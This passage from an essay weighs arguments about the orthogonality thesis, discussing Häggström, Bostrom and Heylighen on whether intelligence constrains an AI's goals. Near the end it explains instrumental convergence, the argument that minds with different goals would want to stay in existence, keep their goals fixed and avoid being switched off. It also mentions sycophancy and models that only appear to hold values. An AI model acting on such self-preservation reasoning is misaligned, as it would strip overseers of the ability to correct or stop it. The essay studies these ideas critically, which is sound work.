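Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent mind could have a fixed final goal like making paperclips. That assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström is sceptical. He also notes that the true morality might not favour humans. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might replace us with something that feels more pleasure.

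Bostrom also replies that a mind could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral truths fully. *The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, counters that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out many combinations of intelligence and goal. If discovering such truths takes a special moral sense, a good planner could lack it, but if it takes only the ordinary reasoning that a good planner already has, Bostrom's reply fails.

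Part of the dispute is about how to define intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests counting the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. Under that definition, the paperclip machine would be less intelligent than it seemed, but it would still be just as good at making paperclips.

The available evidence gives this objection little support. In people, g does not correlate with cooperation or agreeableness, as we might expect it to if better reasoning reliably improved values. Humans may be too alike in intelligence for the effect to show, however. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly argues that language models have become far more capable in three years but still have faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But these faults may still have become rarer, and some of the others the paper lists, such as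 making up facts, are failures of ability more than of values.

### Whether goals and abilities are entangled

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real minds don't hold their goals separately from their abilities, unlike the satellite navigation system, in which the driver types in the destination. An animal spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors' sense of taste protected them from poison. The taste gives the animal information about the berry and at the same time makes it want to stop eating. On this account, evolution has spread thousands of such reactions throughout the body and brain, and together they make up both what an animal knows and what it values.

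Heylighen thinks something similar happens in language models. They learn from text by people who had values as well as knowledge, so a model that predicts what such people would write will pick up both. If someone asked for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, he expects the model would discuss wire and machinery and never suggest human flesh, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

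He also argues that a mind with only one goal could not be very intelligent. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, floods, power cuts and endless other things. If it replaced wood with metal to keep out termites, it would have to worry more about rust. Nothing could check all the combinations, a difficulty known as the frame problem. People avoid it because their many values and habits make most possibilities seem irrelevant before they think of them.

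Heylighen is right that intelligent minds need some way to ignore most possibilities, but it doesn't have to involve human values. Go has too many possible games for any computer to check. AlphaGo learned which moves were worth considering, and its only goal was to win. The real world is much more complex than a board game, but Heylighen has not shown that a mind needs several final goals to cope with it. A mind with one final goal might need only a good sense of what matters to that goal.

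Crime novels and court reports are full of plans for murder and theft, so Heylighen is also wrong to think the training text is highly unlikely to contain them. A model that learns to continue any text must also learn how villains reason. Even if its usual answers are decent, someone can still train it further towards a different goal. Heylighen offers thought experiments about what models would do, but no experiments that test how far their abilities depend on their values.

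In trained systems, abilities are nevertheless likely to be somewhat tied to goals. Suppose a chess program learns by trial and error which moves tend to lead to a win. If its owner then wants games to last as long as possible, much of what it has learned will be of little use. A program that instead predicts how each game might continue, and picks moves that suit its current goal, would largely avoid this causal constraint and could switch goals more easily.

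Values and knowledge could also be inseparable within a mind without its intelligence predicting its goals. Humans are Heylighen's main example of such minds, yet a person's g predicts almost nothing about how cooperative she is. If he is right, changing what someone values might change how well she thinks, but equally intelligent people could still value very different things.

### What is possible and what is likely

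Bostrom and Heylighen contradict each other less than they seem to, because a goal can be possible for an intelligent mind without being likely. Bostrom states in a footnote that his thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine any goal we liked. Showing that evolved or trained minds usually mix goals with abilities therefore does not refute him. But the thesis does not show that strange goals are likely, so anyone who uses it to predict what an AI will want also needs an argument about how people will build that AI.

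Those further arguments depend on how the AI is built. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with humanlike values, because human values are complicated. The opposite may be true of models trained on human writing. They may pick up something like human values from the training, while giving them a single fixed goal takes extra work. This remains uncertain, because a model could also learn to write as if it had those values without acting on them.

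High intelligence may narrow what a mind is likely to want as a means, even if it doesn't limit the mind's final goal. Bostrom argues that minds with very different final goals would often want the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged, and that a more intelligent mind is more likely to notice when these would help. For example, a mind that wants to count grains of sand and one that wants to make paperclips would both have a reason to avoid being switched off.

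Intelligence might also limit a mind's goals without leading every intelligent mind to the same one. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, imagines a mind revising its goals over time until they settle. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on almost any goal, whereas if moral truths compelled every intelligent mind, all of them would settle on the same one. But there might be a limited number of stable goals, as rain falling on a mountain range ends up in one of a few lakes. Designers then couldn't give a mind any lasting goal they liked, but they could influence which stable goal it reached by choosing its initial goals.
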